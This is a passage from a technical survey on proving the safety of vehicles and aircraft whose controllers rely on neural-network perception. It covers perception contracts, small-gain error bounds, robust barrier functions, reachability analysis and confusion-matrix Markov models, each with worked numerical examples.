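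After 12 rounds, DaRePC found a set of lighting conditions with a contract that kept the reachable set inside the corridor. It had removed much of the range below a brightness of 0.6 and above 1.15. It had also removed a patch at nearly normal brightness with the sun at 0.25 to 0.4 radians, because glare hid the runway points. At the same sun angles but a brightness of only 0.4 to 0.6, perception was reliable, since the sun made up for the dim light. Separate limits on brightness and sun angle would have either included the conditions with glare or excluded usable ones.

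The algorithm removes a condition when it cannot prove safety there, so a removed condition may still be safe. Li and colleagues ran ten simulations in the removed conditions, and eight left the corridor. The other two suggest that the algorithm also removed some usable weather conditions.

Sometimes removing environments isn't enough. Li and colleagues repeated the analysis with a wider range of starting positions, including heights from 100 to 140 m instead of 118 to 122 m. After splitting the starting states five times and shrinking the environments eight times, DaRePC returned a counterexample. All 30 simulations from it left the corridor. In the theory behind the algorithm, a counterexample always includes the nominal environment, so better light would not keep those approaches in the corridor. Engineers would have to restrict the starting positions or change the system.

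The second test used a drone with a 12-dimensional state that flies through a series of gates in a photorealistic simulator, under different fog and light conditions. The drone estimates its position by moving many guesses forward in time and keeping those that match the camera image. Because this kind of perception is very sensitive, Li and colleagues required the contract to cover only 70% of the estimates. After 23 refinements, they had a contract for a region around clear, bright conditions. All 20 simulations inside that region met the requirement, and 19 of the 20 outside it failed.

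Coverage of 70% or even 90% is far from conformance. In 30 simulated aircraft approaches under the accepted conditions, 410 of about 30,000 estimates fell outside the contract, or about 14 per approach. All 30 approaches still stayed in the corridor, though one left the reachable set. This result is encouraging, but the proof does not explain it, because the proof assumes that every estimate satisfies the contract.

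The sample size comes from the same inequality that Hsieh and colleagues used, solved for n:

n = −ln δ / 2ε²

For the aircraft, Li and colleagues wanted a margin ε of 1 percentage point and a 0.1% chance of error, which requires about 34,500 images. They used 40,000 and measured a coverage of 92.4%. Strictly, the inequality applies only to a contract chosen before the test images are drawn, but they used the same images to set the radius. The effect is probably small with so many images, but a separate test set would remove the doubt.

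Li and colleagues prove that DaRePC always ends with either a contract or a counterexample, under assumptions including that the contract approaches the network's actual output as the environments shrink towards the nominal one. They tested this assumption on 80,000 images from the landing system. After three and six rounds of shrinking, each new contract lay inside the previous one, and the share of estimates it covered rose from 85.9% to 87.5% and then 89.1%. These results support the assumption but can't establish it for every state. The theorem also assumes full conformance, which neither experiment achieved.

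### Contracts for stability

Staying in a safe set is a weaker requirement than stability. A stable system returns towards its target after a disturbance and stays near it. With a broken sensor that always reported a centred car, the small lane keeper stayed in its lane but never moved back to the centre. Engineers prove stability with a Lyapunov function, which is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and decreases as the system moves. V played a similar role in the lane-keeping experiments, but it was only required not to increase.

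For the small car, let V be |d|, the distance from the centre, which must fall by at least 10% at each step. When the car is right of centre, this permits errors from −0.8d to 2.8d. The broken sensor's error, −d, is outside this range, so the sensor no longer conforms.

The allowed error shrinks to zero at the centre, as it does under the milder rule that |d| never increase. A set large enough to contain a real camera's errors is therefore too large for a proof that the car reaches the exact centre. But if the error never exceeds 5 cm, each step gives |d'| ≤ 0.5|d| + 2.5 cm, which proves the weaker claim that the car settles to within about 5 cm of the centre.

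In *Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains*, Li, Ji and colleagues (2025) synthesise a contract from data together with models of the controller and the vehicle. They use the contract as a specification for the neural network that estimates the state. If the network meets the specification, the closed loop is stable.

Li and colleagues also use the contracts to find the controller's operational design domain. For this, the environment must be describable by a finite list of numbers, such as the brightness and sun angle in the earlier landing study. Their example is again an automated landing system, but its images come from Google Earth as well as from rendered simulations. The Google Earth images are useful because they contain details of real terrain that nobody designed for a test, although they were not taken by a camera on a landing aircraft.

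### Labels and unsampled states

In the lane, crop-row, landing and drone experiments above, the labels came from simulators, which provide the exact true state. On a real vehicle, Hsieh and colleagues suggest taking them from other accurate sensors, such as GPS. Any error in the label then becomes an error in the measured perception error. Suppose the small car is at the right-hand edge and perception outputs −0.05 m. The error is −1.05 m, which breaks the contract. If the label places the car 10 cm closer to the centre, the measured error is −0.95 m, which the contract permits at that position. Engineers would have to keep a margin at least as large as the label's possible error. The crop robot has little room for such a margin, since it hits the corn when 38 cm off centre.

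Learning a formula also requires a second kind of label, which marks each estimate as safe or unsafe. This label depends on the vehicle model. Astorga and colleagues show an image of a three-lane road in which LaneNet detected only two lanes. The car was in the right-hand lane, but the controller acted as if the car were in the left-hand lane and did not steer right. The car stayed within the invariant only at low speed. The same estimate is therefore a positive example if the model includes only low speeds and a negative one if the model includes higher speeds.

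The proof and the data also cover different states. Gurobi searches a continuous range of states, so correctness extends to positions where nobody took an image. Conformance is known only for the sampled positions, lighting and roads. Even 3 cm from the nearest training image, the network may violate a contract that is correct there, and the data would not show it.

How engineers choose the samples also matters. Hsieh and colleagues sampled positions and headings uniformly, and warn that their precision is not the probability that the car is safe. A real car spends much more time in some states than in others. In the flight experiments, the difference between the sampled states and those visited in simulation happened to raise coverage. The aircraft's contract covered 92.4% of the training estimates and 98.6% of those from simulated approaches, and the drone's figures were 72.4% and 93.6%.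 Coverage would be lower than in training for a vehicle that spent its time in the states where perception is weakest. Like Păsăreanu and colleagues, Li and colleagues assume in their 2023 method that the conditions in use follow the same distribution as the samples.

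## Bounded estimation error and robust control

Labelled images can bound the perception error at positions between the sampled ones only if something limits how fast the error can change. Dean and colleagues' 2019 method relies on such a limit. They consider a linear system, in which the next state is a fixed matrix times the current state, plus the effects of the command and outside disturbances. They also assume a given state always produces the same image, so the perception error depends only on the state.

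Their error model has two numbers. R0 is the largest error at any training position. S is the slope, the most by which the error can change per metre of distance from a training position. Within some radius r of a training position x_d, the error therefore satisfies

‖e(x)‖ ≤ R0 + S‖x − x_d‖

If R0 = 0.1 m and S = 0.5, the small lane keeper's error is at most 0.1 m at a training position and at most 0.25 m when the car is 0.3 m away from one.

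This bound helps only while the car stays near its training data. An error can push the car away from that data, where the next error may be larger and push it further, so a proof has to rule out this feedback.

### The small-gain argument

Dean and colleagues do this with a second inequality, which limits how far errors can move the car. It introduces the planned deviation δ, which is the largest distance between the training data and the path the car would follow if perception were exact. It also introduces the gain ‖Φ‖, which is the furthest that a sequence of errors of at most 1 m each can move the car from that path.

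For the small car, d' = 0.5d − 0.5e. An error of 1 m moves the car 0.5 m at the next step, and the effect then halves at every step. If the error stays at 1 m, the effects add up to 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + … = 1 m, so the gain is 1.

Let E be the largest error during a run and D the largest distance from the training data. The two inequalities are

E ≤ S·D + R0

D ≤ δ + ‖Φ‖·E

Putting the second into the first gives E ≤ S·δ + S‖Φ‖·E + R0. If S‖Φ‖ is less than 1, we can collect the E terms and divide:

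E ≤ (S·δ + R0) / (1 − S‖Φ‖)

An error of 1 cm can move the car by ‖Φ‖ cm, which can add S‖Φ‖ cm to the error. If S‖Φ‖ is below 1, each trip around the loop adds less error than the one before, and the total stays finite. Control engineers call this a small-gain argument.

The December 2019 text of the paper prints the numerator as δ + R0, without the factor S, but its two lemmas lead to the formula above. The printed error bound is larger than necessary when S is below 1 and smaller than the lemmas support when S is above 1.

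Suppose the lane keeper has S = 0.5, R0 = 0.1 m and δ = 0.2 m. Then

E ≤ (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.1) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.4 m

D ≤ 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6 m

If the training images come from the lane centre, the car stays within 0.6 m of the centre, well inside the 1 m limit.

The slope bound has to hold everywhere the car might go, so r must be at least 0.6 m here. As in the proof for perception contracts, this isn't circular, because each position depends only on earlier errors. Dean and colleagues write the requirement as a limit on the gain:

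‖Φ‖ ≤ (1 − δ/r) / (S + R0/r)

With r = 0.6 m, the limit on the right-hand side is exactly 1, which the small car just meets. If engineers had checked the slope only up to 0.5 m, the limit would be 0.86 and the proof would fail.

### When the slope is too steep

The bounds grow quickly as S approaches 1. At S = 0.7, the small car's deviation can reach 1 m, the edge of its safe range. At S = 0.9, the bound is 3 m, which is too large to show that the car stays within that range.

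Beyond S = 1, the car itself can become unstable. Suppose the error is e = −s·d, so that perception underestimates every offset in proportion to its size. The loop becomes

d' = 0.5d + 0.5s·d = 0.5(1 + s)d

The offset shrinks if s is below 1 and grows if s is above 1. The case s = 1 is the broken sensor that always reports a centred car. At s = 1.2, a car 20 cm right of centre appears to be 4 cm left of it, so the controller steers further right. The offset grows by 10% per step, and the car leaves its lane after 17 steps.

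With the opposite sign, the same slope can be harmless. If e = +s·d, perception overestimates the offset, and the loop becomes d' = 0.5(1 − s)d, which is stable for every s below 3. The small-gain condition rejects all slopes of 1 or more because it uses only the size of the slope. A perception contract can allow different errors in the two directions, so it can accept some of the cases that the small-gain condition rejects.

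Dean and colleagues prove that, for some systems, the condition can't be relaxed without knowing the direction of the error. If a constant error is the one that moves the system furthest, as it is for the small car, then some error function with slope S makes the system unstable as soon as S‖Φ‖ reaches 1.

They also use the condition to design controllers. Among controllers whose gain is small enough, their method searches for the one that follows its route best. A controller that reacts less to the camera is less sensitive to errors, but it also tracks its route less closely. For the small car, no choice of steering strength brings the gain below 1, because a constant error of 10 cm eventually leaves the car 10 cm off centre however strongly it steers. S‖Φ‖ can therefore fall below 1 only if the network has a smaller slope.

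### Measuring the slope

To estimate S, Dean and colleagues sample extra images around each training position and take the steepest slope they observe, Ŝ. The true slope may be steeper between samples, so they add a margin. If every nearby position is within a distance ε of a sample, then

S ≤ Ŝ(1 + ε/τ) + Lε/τ

Here L limits how fast the error can change between any two nearby positions, and the steepest slope occurs more than τ from the training position. With Ŝ = 0.4, L = 1, τ = 10 cm and samples 1 cm apart, the slope is at most 0.54. Halving the spacing lowers this bound to 0.47.

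The number of samples does not depend on the number of pixels, which is an advantage with cameras, but it grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Covering a radius of 0.6 m at a spacing of 1 cm takes about 60 samples for one variable, 3,600 for two and 13 million for four. L and τ also remain assumptions. The method needs a worst case, which is hard to get from samples. Dean and colleagues point out that the bootstrap, a common way to measure uncertainty by resampling the data, usually can't estimate a maximum reliably.

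The experiments used synthetic 64 × 64 pixel images of a blurry white circle and 800 × 600 dashboard-camera images from the driving simulator CARLA. In both cases, the controller moved a point mass around a repeating route by setting its acceleration. A linear map located the circle in the synthetic images. In CARLA, the position estimates came from either a convolutional network trained on about 30,000 images or a program that matched visual features against a database of about 200 images with known positions.

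For all three, the error stayed below a line that rose with distance from the nearest training point, as the model assumes. Over 200 runs per setting, the controllers designed with the small-gain condition stayed near the training data, while two standard designs without it drifted away until perception failed. One of the standard designs was built to withstand any bounded error, so the benefit came from accounting for how the error grows. The feature-matching program can abruptly violate the slope bound when it fails to find matches, but this didn't happen under the small-gain controllers. These experiments are good evidence for the mechanism, though they used a point mass on a fixed route, which is much simpler than a car in traffic.

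### Barrier functions for an uncertain state

The small-gain argument applies to linear systems and keeps them near their data. *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Dean, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) extended the idea to nonlinear systems and to a safe set that engineers choose directly.

A control barrier function B(x) is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. Its rate of change has two parts: P(x), which happens whatever the controller does, and Q(x)·u, which depends on the command u. The system stays safe if every command satisfies

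P(x) + Q(x)·u ≥ −αB(x)

where α is a positive constant in the simplest case. Well inside the set, B may fall quickly. Near the edge it may fall only slowly, and at the edge it can't fall at all.

A controller that sees only an estimate x̂ cannot check this condition at the true state. If the estimate is within ε of the truth, though, P, Q and αB can differ between the two points only by limited amounts. Let L_P, L_Q and L_B be the most that each of them can change per unit of distance. The measurement-robust condition subtracts the worst possible difference:

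P(x̂) + Q(x̂)·u − ε(L_P + L_B + L_Q‖u‖) ≥ −αB(x̂)

The margin grows with the size of the command, because a larger command does more damage if its actual effect differs from the predicted effect.

Suppose the small car's controller now sets its sideways speed u continuously, positive to the left. Near the right-hand edge, B = 1 − d, and B rises at the rate u. With α = 1, the ordinary condition is u ≥ −(1 − d). If the car is exactly at the edge but perception outputs 0.8 m, a controller that uses the estimate without correction may steer the car right at 0.2 m/s, and the car leaves its lane. With ε = 0.2 m, the robust condition requires u ≥ 0, so the car can't move further right. In this simple case, the method amounts to moving the edge of the lane inwards by 20 cm.

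A safety filter takes the command that an ordinary controller proposes and finds the nearest one that satisfies the condition. This is a convex optimisation problem, which a computer can solve quickly enough to run during control. Sometimes no command satisfies the condition, so in practice engineers let the program violate it with a large penalty, and the strict guarantee no longer applies.

Dean and colleagues also turned the condition around to find how much error the system can tolerate at each true state. A safe command always exists if

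ε(x) < max{ ‖Q(x)‖ / 2L_Q , (P(x) + αB(x)) / 2(L_P + L_B) }

The first term is large where commands strongly affect B, and the second is large where the system would be safe without any command. The factor of 2 appears because the controller uses the estimate while the formula uses the true state, so the error between them is counted a second time.

This result indicates where to collect data. Dean and Recht (2020), in *Certainty Equivalent Perception-Based Control*, had proved an error bound for kernel regression, which predicts from similar training examples. In a simplified form of such a bound, the error at x is at most Lγ + σ/√n, where n is the number of training points within a distance γ of x, L measures how fast the prediction problem changes with the state, and σ measures the noise. If the tolerable error is ε̄(x), the data must satisfy

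n > σ² / (ε̄(x) − Lγ)²

Engineers need four times as many images where the tolerance left after subtracting Lγ is half as large. Uniform sampling therefore wastes images in states that tolerate large errors.

Both experiments used a simulated Segway that must keep its pitch angle and pitch rate within limits. In the first, the researchers subtracted a constant 0.2 from the measured pitch angle. In the second, kernel regression estimated the Segway's position and pitch from a fixed camera, after training on 800 images with noisy labels. Each time, the Segway left the safe set under an ordinary barrier filter but stayed inside it under the robust one.

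The largest error in the robust camera run was 0.201, slightly above the filter's bound of 0.2, so the theorem did not strictly cover that run. The researchers also estimated the constants L_P, L_Q and L_B from a grid of sampled states, so these constants, like S in the earlier method, could be larger between the samples.

### Learning the error bound and the controller together

A single error bound ε for all states must be large enough for the state where perception is least accurate. *Learning Certifiably Robust Controllers Using Fragile Perception* (Sun, Musavi and colleagues, 2022) presents a method that learns a different bound for each estimate. It uses Gaussian processes, a regression method that returns both a prediction and its uncertainty. Given an estimate, the method outputs an ellipsoid that should contain the true state with 95% probability. If perception usually places the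 car 40 cm too far left, the method can learn this and centre the ellipsoid 40 cm to the right of the estimate.

Two neural networks then learn a controller and a barrier function together. Training penalises them whenever the barrier condition fails at a sampled state inside an ellipsoid. If failures remain, the ellipsoid there may be too large for any single command to be safe, so the algorithm collects more perception data nearby and trains again. If failures persist after a set number of rounds, the algorithm returns the problem cases to the engineers. More data can't always help, because perception may give the same output for two states that need opposite commands.

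Sun and colleagues tested this on a simple vehicle, a cart balancing a pole, and a car keeping its lane in CARLA with a deep network for lane detection. They started the runs in states from which the system would leave the safe set within a second without control. When the controller treated the perception output as correct, 58%, 85% and 61% of the ten-second runs were unsafe, respectively. Controllers that accounted for the learned errors were much safer. Choosing new samples where training had failed required fewer samples than uniform sampling.

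The word "certifiably" in the title needs qualification, because the theorem requires the barrier condition to hold for every possible estimate, while the training checks it at only 10,000 sampled estimates, with 32 possible true states for each. Sun and colleagues also warn that the 95% applies to each state separately, not to a whole run. If misses were independent, a run of 100 estimates would stay inside all its ellipsoids only 0.6% of the time. Bounds that hold with a stated probability over a whole run need a different construction.

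### What robustness costs

Tolerating larger errors usually means relying less on the camera. Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2019) proved in *Accuracy Prevents Robustness in Perception-based Control* that this reduces accuracy in good conditions. They studied linear filters, which combine each new measurement, weighted by a gain K, with a prediction from the system's earlier state. If engineers know the noise statistics, they can use the Kalman filter, whose K gives the smallest average squared error.

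Suppose the small car's prediction and its camera reading each have an independent typical error of 10 cm. The Kalman filter weights them equally, and its typical error is 7.1 cm. A filter that gives the camera a weight of 0.3 has a typical error of 7.6 cm. If rain then doubles the camera's error to 20 cm and nobody retunes the filters, the Kalman filter's error rises to 11.2 cm and the other filter's error rises to 9.2 cm.

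Al Makdah and colleagues measure sensitivity by how fast the average squared error grows as the measurement noise grows. They prove that the lowest achievable sensitivity falls strictly as the permitted error rises. The Kalman filter is at one end of this trade-off, with the smallest error and the highest sensitivity. A filter that ignores the camera is at the other end, at least when the system is stable without control.

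In a simulated vehicle, the controller with the Kalman filter followed its route better under the assumed measurement noise, and the one with a robust filter did better when the noise variance was 25 times the assumed value. The theorem assumes Gaussian noise, but real perception errors often aren't Gaussian, so the comparison was repeated with errors from the CARLA simulator in clear and rainy weather. Of the six filters tested, the most accurate in clear weather again had the largest relative deterioration in rain. The same trade-off appeared in closed-loop performance.

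The title is broader than the theorem, which compares filters that use the same perception module and doesn't show that accurate networks are fragile. For any fixed K, a better network reduces the error and leaves the sensitivity unchanged. The theorem also concerns average error, so a filter that is robust in this sense can still allow a rare error that causes a crash.

### Searching for the worst sequence of errors

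Barrier methods require first finding a suitable function B. In *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025) note that a measurement-robust barrier function may not exist if the error bound is too large. They report that in 2025 Nanayakkara and colleagues removed the need to fix the bound in advance, and Das and colleagues adapted the method during operation to make it less conservative. Lin and colleagues instead take an existing controller and compute every starting state from which some sequence of errors leads to failure.

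The calculation works backwards from failure. If the small car's error can be up to 1.2 m, the next offset can be as large as 0.5|d| + 0.6, because the worst error always pushes the car outwards.

- The car can leave its lane in one step if |d| is above 0.8 m.
- It can leave within two steps if it can first get beyond 0.8 m, which is possible if |d| is above 0.4 m.
- It can leave within three steps from anywhere, because even a centred car can reach 0.6 m at the first step.

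The worst run starts at the centre and goes to 0.6 m, then 0.9 m, then 1.05 m. No such run exists under the 1 m bound from the contract example.

For systems that move continuously, the same reasoning leads to the Hamilton-Jacobi equation. Its solution gives the smallest safety margin that the errors can produce from each state and time. A computer solves the equation on a grid, finding at each point the error that reduces the margin fastest. Standard versions of the method assume that the controller knows the true state. Lin and colleagues avoid this assumption by fixing the controller and treating it, the perception module and the vehicle as one system whose only inputs are the errors and outside disturbances.

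If the controller is a simple formula, the program can find the worst error exactly. If it is a neural network, a verification tool computes a range that contains every command the network could give, and the program uses the worst command in that range. The result is still sound, but it may mark some safe states as unsafe.

Lin and colleagues first consider an aircraft taxiing at 5 m/s, which must stay within 10 m of the centre line. A network estimates its offset and heading using images from a camera on the wing. They chose error bounds that covered a given share of the errors on simulated test images, then checked 20 seconds of taxiing, starting on the centre line. They could prove safety with bounds that covered up to 99.68% of the errors. Each calculation took at most two seconds on a graphics processor.

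The remaining 0.32% is about one error in 310, and the proof doesn't cover a run that contains one. At 99.7% coverage, the original controller failed, but others with different steering settings passed. The method also produces the worst-case runs, which show why a controller fails. With one setting, the controller reacted so strongly to misjudged offsets that it drove the aircraft off the side. With another, it relied too much on heading, so the aircraft could drift off course while appearing aligned.

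The second case is a rover that drives among obstacles in the dark. Its position error can grow by 0.1 m in each direction for every second since it last switched on its headlights. Lin and colleagues computed how long the rover could safely drive without light from each state, and used the answer to switch on the lights only when necessary. They also tested 10,000 random runs from each grid point, but these missed many of the unsafe states. A dangerous sequence of errors can be very unlikely to occur at random, even when it is easy to find by working backwards.

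In a simplified version with one obstacle, they compared their grid method with NNV 2.0, a tool that encloses the reachable states in simple shapes. NNV's unsafe region was 1.86 times as large as theirs after 0.5 seconds and 3.17 times as large after 2.5 seconds. The excess grows because NNV carries its shapes forward from step to step, which the grid method doesn't do. The grid method was also faster, taking about 27 seconds on a graphics processor, while NNV took 15 minutes on 24 processor cores.

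The grid is also the method's main weakness. The taxiing aircraft has three state variables, so a grid with 101 points per variable has about a million points. The landing aircraft that Li and colleagues studied has six variables, so the same resolution would require about a trillion points. Lin and colleagues suggest learned approximations for larger systems but leave them to future work.

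## Confusion matrices as perception models

Engineers routinely evaluate classifiers with confusion matrices, which count, for each true class, how many test images the network assigned to each class. A confusion matrix includes every observed error, whereas Lin and colleagues could prove that a taxiing aircraft was safe only by leaving out 0.32% of its perception errors. An error model based on a confusion matrix yields a probability of failure instead of a yes-or-no proof, so it works even for a network that often makes dangerous mistakes.

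### From counts to a Markov chain

Păsăreanu and colleagues ran TaxiNet, the network in Boeing's experimental taxiing system, on 11,108 images and sorted its estimates of offset and heading into classes. Five offset classes, each 3.2 m wide, run from 8 m left of the centerline to 8 m right of it. Three heading classes divide the range from −35° to 35° into left, straight and right. Leaving either range counts as a failure, because the aircraft is then off the taxiway or at an angle that is hard to recover from.

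The counts for heading are:

| True heading | Reported straight | Reported left | Reported right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight (class 0) | 4,748 | 2,139 | 148 |
| Left (class 1) | 91 | 2,010 | 0 |
| Right (class 2) | 744 | 211 | 1,017 |

Dividing each count by its row total gives the probability of each report for a given true heading. The first row has 7,035 images, so an aircraft pointing straight is reported as straight with probability 4,748/7,035 = 0.675, left with probability 0.304 and right with probability 0.021. Because each row is divided by its own total, having over three times as many straight images as left ones doesn't skew these probabilities.

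Write α(s, y) for the probability that perception reports y in true state s. With g for the controller and f for the dynamics, the probability of moving from s to s' is

P(s, s') = sum of α(s, y) over every y for which f(s, g(y)) = s'

We work out where each possible report would send the aircraft and add up the probabilities of those that lead to the same place. The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state. Its size depends on the number of classes, not on the number of pixels or network parameters.

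### One step by hand

If the aircraft is on the centre line and pointing straight, the offset table gives a probability of 0.842 that it appears centred, 0.010 that it appears left and 0.148 that it appears right. The model treats offset and heading errors as independent, so we can multiply their probabilities.

The controller steers back towards the line if the aircraft appears off-centre, unless the aircraft already appears to be pointing back. If the aircraft appears centred, the controller corrects the heading. The three possible commands therefore have these probabilities:

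- straight on: 0.842 × 0.675 + 0.010 × 0.021 + 0.148 × 0.304 = 0.614
- turn right: 0.842 × 0.304 + 0.010 × (0.675 + 0.304) = 0.266
- turn left: 0.842 × 0.021 + 0.148 × (0.675 + 0.021) = 0.121

In the motion model, a turn from a straight heading moves the aircraft one offset class in the direction of the turn and leaves it pointing that way. After one step, the aircraft has only a 61% probability of still being centred and straight, and a 27% probability of being right of the line and pointing right.

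From there, a second right turn would take the heading past 35°. The controller commands that turn almost only when perception wrongly reports both the offset as centred (probability 0.339) and the heading as left (0.107). The total probability of a second right turn is 0.037, so the aircraft turns too far within its first two moves with probability 0.266 × 0.037, or about 1%.

The calculation also shows which errors matter. TaxiNet almost never confused the left side of the taxiway with the right, but it reported 211 of the 1,972 right-pointing images as left-pointing. Mistaking straight for left is ten times as common in the data, but a single such mistake doesn't end the run.

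### The probability of failure

A probabilistic model checker repeats this calculation for every state and every step. Let F_n(s) be the probability of failing within n moves from state s. It is 1 if s is already a failure, and otherwise

F_n(s) = sum of P(s, s') × F_{n−1}(s') over all s'

with F_0(s) = 0. Păsăreanu and colleagues used the model checker PRISM, which took less than 0.1 seconds per query. They plot the failure probabilities without printing the values, but the values follow from their published code. For an aircraft that starts centred and straight, they are:

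| | Leaves the taxiway | Turns too far |
|---|---|---|
| 3 moves | 0.9% | 1.7% |
| 3 moves, with guard | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| 29 moves | 21% | 25% |
| 29 moves, with guard | 14% | 13% |

A run ends at its first failure, so the two columns can be added together. Without the guard, 46% of runs fail within 29 moves. This is not a forecast for a real aircraft, because a single wrong turn in the model shifts the aircraft by a full 3.2 m class. The comparison between rows is more informative than the percentages.

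The guard is a check that rejects images on which TaxiNet is likely to be wrong. Păsăreanu and colleagues took 5,554 other images and used decision trees to find patterns of neuron activity that occurred only when TaxiNet's estimate of the offset was wrong by more than 1 m or its estimate of the heading by more than 5°. One pattern occurred in 755 images, all with errors above at least one of those limits. In operation, the system rejects any image that matches a pattern and takes another. It aborts after ten rejections in a row.

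Of the 11,108 images, 9,125 passed the guard. Heading accuracy was 76% on these images, compared with 69.99% on the full set, and offset accuracy was 65.78%, compared with 62.39%. These gains seem modest compared with the halving of risk over three moves. The guard helped most with the most important errors, cutting the share of right-pointing images reported as left-pointing from 10.7% to 4.8%.

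The abort probability is less convincing because it treats each new image as an independent draw. If 17.9% of images fail, that assumption gives ten failures in a row a probability of about 3 in 100 million. When one image fails, though, a second taken from the same spot in the same glare will probably fail for the same reason.

The matrix entries are also estimates from a limited number of images. Păsăreanu and colleagues used the tool FACT to turn the counts into confidence intervals for the failure probabilities. Within two hours, FACT could not handle a time limit longer than four steps, which allows three moves, and to get that far they had to delete every transition they had never observed. TaxiNet, for example, mistook none of the 2,101 left-pointing images for right-pointing ones, but a true error rate of 0.14% would still produce that result about one time in 20. In the one case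 they could compute both with and without the deletion, the interval barely changed. Interval models, which give each probability a range, are a more practical way to handle this uncertainty.

### Requirements that extend over time

Some requirements involve more than never reaching a bad state. In *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications*, Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray (2021) consider a car approaching a stretch of pavement that may contain a pedestrian, another object or nothing. If there is a pedestrian, the car must stop just before that stretch. Otherwise, it must not stop there. In either case, it must never stop earlier. They write these rules in linear temporal logic, which combines statements about single moments with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until".

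They build the Markov chain as above, with the true class fixed for the whole run. For each position and speed of the car, and each label that perception could output, their algorithm looks up the car's next state and adds the label's probability to that transition. A model checker then computes the probability that a run satisfies the rules.

Their example shows how a classifier's error rate differs from the system's. At each step the classifier labels a pedestrian correctly with probability 10/15, as an object with probability 2/15 and as empty pavement with probability 3/15. The car can change its speed by only one cell per step. If it starts at ten cells per step, it covers 10 + 9 + … + 1 = 55 cells while braking, which is exactly the distance to the stopping point. It must therefore brake at every step. The label "object" also makes it slow down, so either "pedestrian" or "object" will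 do for the first nine steps, but the last label has to be "pedestrian". The probability of stopping correctly is

(12/15)⁹ × 10/15 ≈ 0.089

With a classifier that is right two times out of three, the car stops correctly one time in eleven, a probability of 0.0895 (misprinted in the paper as 0.895). At lower starting speeds, the car stops correctly more often because it has time to recover from a wrong label.

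Badithela and colleagues also varied precision and recall. Recall is the share of actual pedestrians that the classifier detects, and precision is the share of its pedestrian reports that are correct. Improving one usually worsens the other, and designers of safety-critical systems tend to favour recall.

A car that moves at most one cell per step shows the effect most clearly, because a single label decides whether it stops. With a recall of 0.9 and a precision of 0.6, the formula of Badithela and colleagues gives a matrix in which the car stops for 90% of pedestrians but also for 30% of empty pavements. With a recall of 0.6 and a precision of 0.9, the figures are 60% and 3%. The first classifier is better at the rule about stopping and the second at the rule about not stopping. The researchers conclude that maximising either measure alone can't satisfy all the requirements. The Markov chain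 expresses both kinds of mistake as probabilities of breaking a rule, so engineers can weigh them against each other.

### Designing the controller around the errors

The calculations so far take the controller as given. *Discrete-Event Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems with Deep-Learning Perception Components* (Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues, 2022) uses the matrix to design the controller. Its method, DeepDECS, leaves the controller's choices as unknowns in the Markov chain and searches for values that meet the requirements. A fuller version with worked examples appeared as *Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems With Deep-Learning Perception Components* (2024).

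In the main example, a robot travels between waypoints while another agent moves nearby. At each waypoint, a network predicts whether the robot is on a collision course, and the controller decides whether to wait or proceed. The journey must be free of collisions with probability at least 0.9. Beyond that, the robot should be as safe and as fast as possible. These goals conflict, so the method returns a range of controllers with different trade-offs.

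DeepDECS also uses checks on the network's output, like the TaxiNet guard. Instead of discarding images that fail, it makes a separate confusion matrix for each result of the check and lets the controller react to the result. One check requires the network's confidence to be at least 0.8, after an adjustment that makes confidence match accuracy more closely. In a test set of 49,000 samples, 28,843 passed. Dividing each count by the number of samples in its true class gives:

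| True situation | Passed, label right | Passed, label wrong | Failed, label right | Failed, label wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision course | 41.0% | 3.2% | 49.6% | 6.3% |
| Clear course | 57.9% | 2.9% | 19.8% | 19.5% |

When the course is clear and the check fails, the label is no better than a coin toss.

In the paper's model, the robot finds another agent nearby 80% of the time it looks, and in a quarter of those cases it is on a collision course. If it proceeds whenever the label is "clear", it sets off on a collision course at 2.8% of waypoints and waits an average of 0.46 times per waypoint. If it also requires the check to pass, the risk falls to 1.2% and the average number of waits rises to 0.81. DeepDECS searches many such rules, including ones that choose at random with set probabilities.

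Calinescu and colleagues prove that adding a check can never make the best available controller worse, because the controller can ignore the result. Even a check that is always wrong is useful, since the controller can do the opposite. In their simulations, controllers with either check achieved better trade-offs than those with none, and controllers with both did best, although none matched perfect perception. When they designed controllers as if every label were correct, the performance predictions were too pessimistic because the network labelled many clear courses as collisions. Only two of these controllers appeared to meet the 0.9 requirement.

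### One matrix for each condition

A single matrix averages over all the conditions in the test images, which can be misleading. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* divides Boeing's images into bright and dark ones, and finds that TaxiNet's heading accuracy was 91.25% in bright light and 53.87% in the dark. In the dark, TaxiNet classified a centred, straight aircraft as pointing left in 621 images and classified it correctly in 499. The paper also uses matrices for pairs of offset and heading, so it doesn't have to treat the two errors as independent.

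Each matrix gives its own Markov chain. To combine them, the researchers summarise a period of fixed length, such as 20 steps in the dark, by a table A and a list b. An entry of A is the probability of starting the period in one safe state and ending it in another. An entry of b is the probability of failing during the period from a given starting state. If one period has the summary (A₁, b₁) and the next has (A₂, b₂), the two together have

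A = A₁A₂ and b = b₁ + A₁b₂

The second formula adds the probability of failing in the first period to that of surviving it and failing in the second.

Suppose a system has two safe states. A period that starts in state 1 ends there with probability 0.6, in state 2 with probability 0.2 and in failure with probability 0.2. A period that starts in state 2 ends in failure with probability 0.1. A system that starts in state 1 therefore fails within two periods with probability 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.34.

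For TaxiNet, the researchers computed the worst failure probability over two periods of 20 steps, for an aircraft that starts centred and straight with probability at least 0.9:

| Lighting | Probability of failure |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark, then dark | 55.1% |
| Single matrix for all images | 30.7% |

The single matrix overstates the risk in bright light by a factor of ten and understates it in the dark by almost half. It models lighting that changes at random at every step, which no real aircraft experiences. This is the strongest evidence in the TaxiNet work that an error model needs to match the conditions of a particular run.

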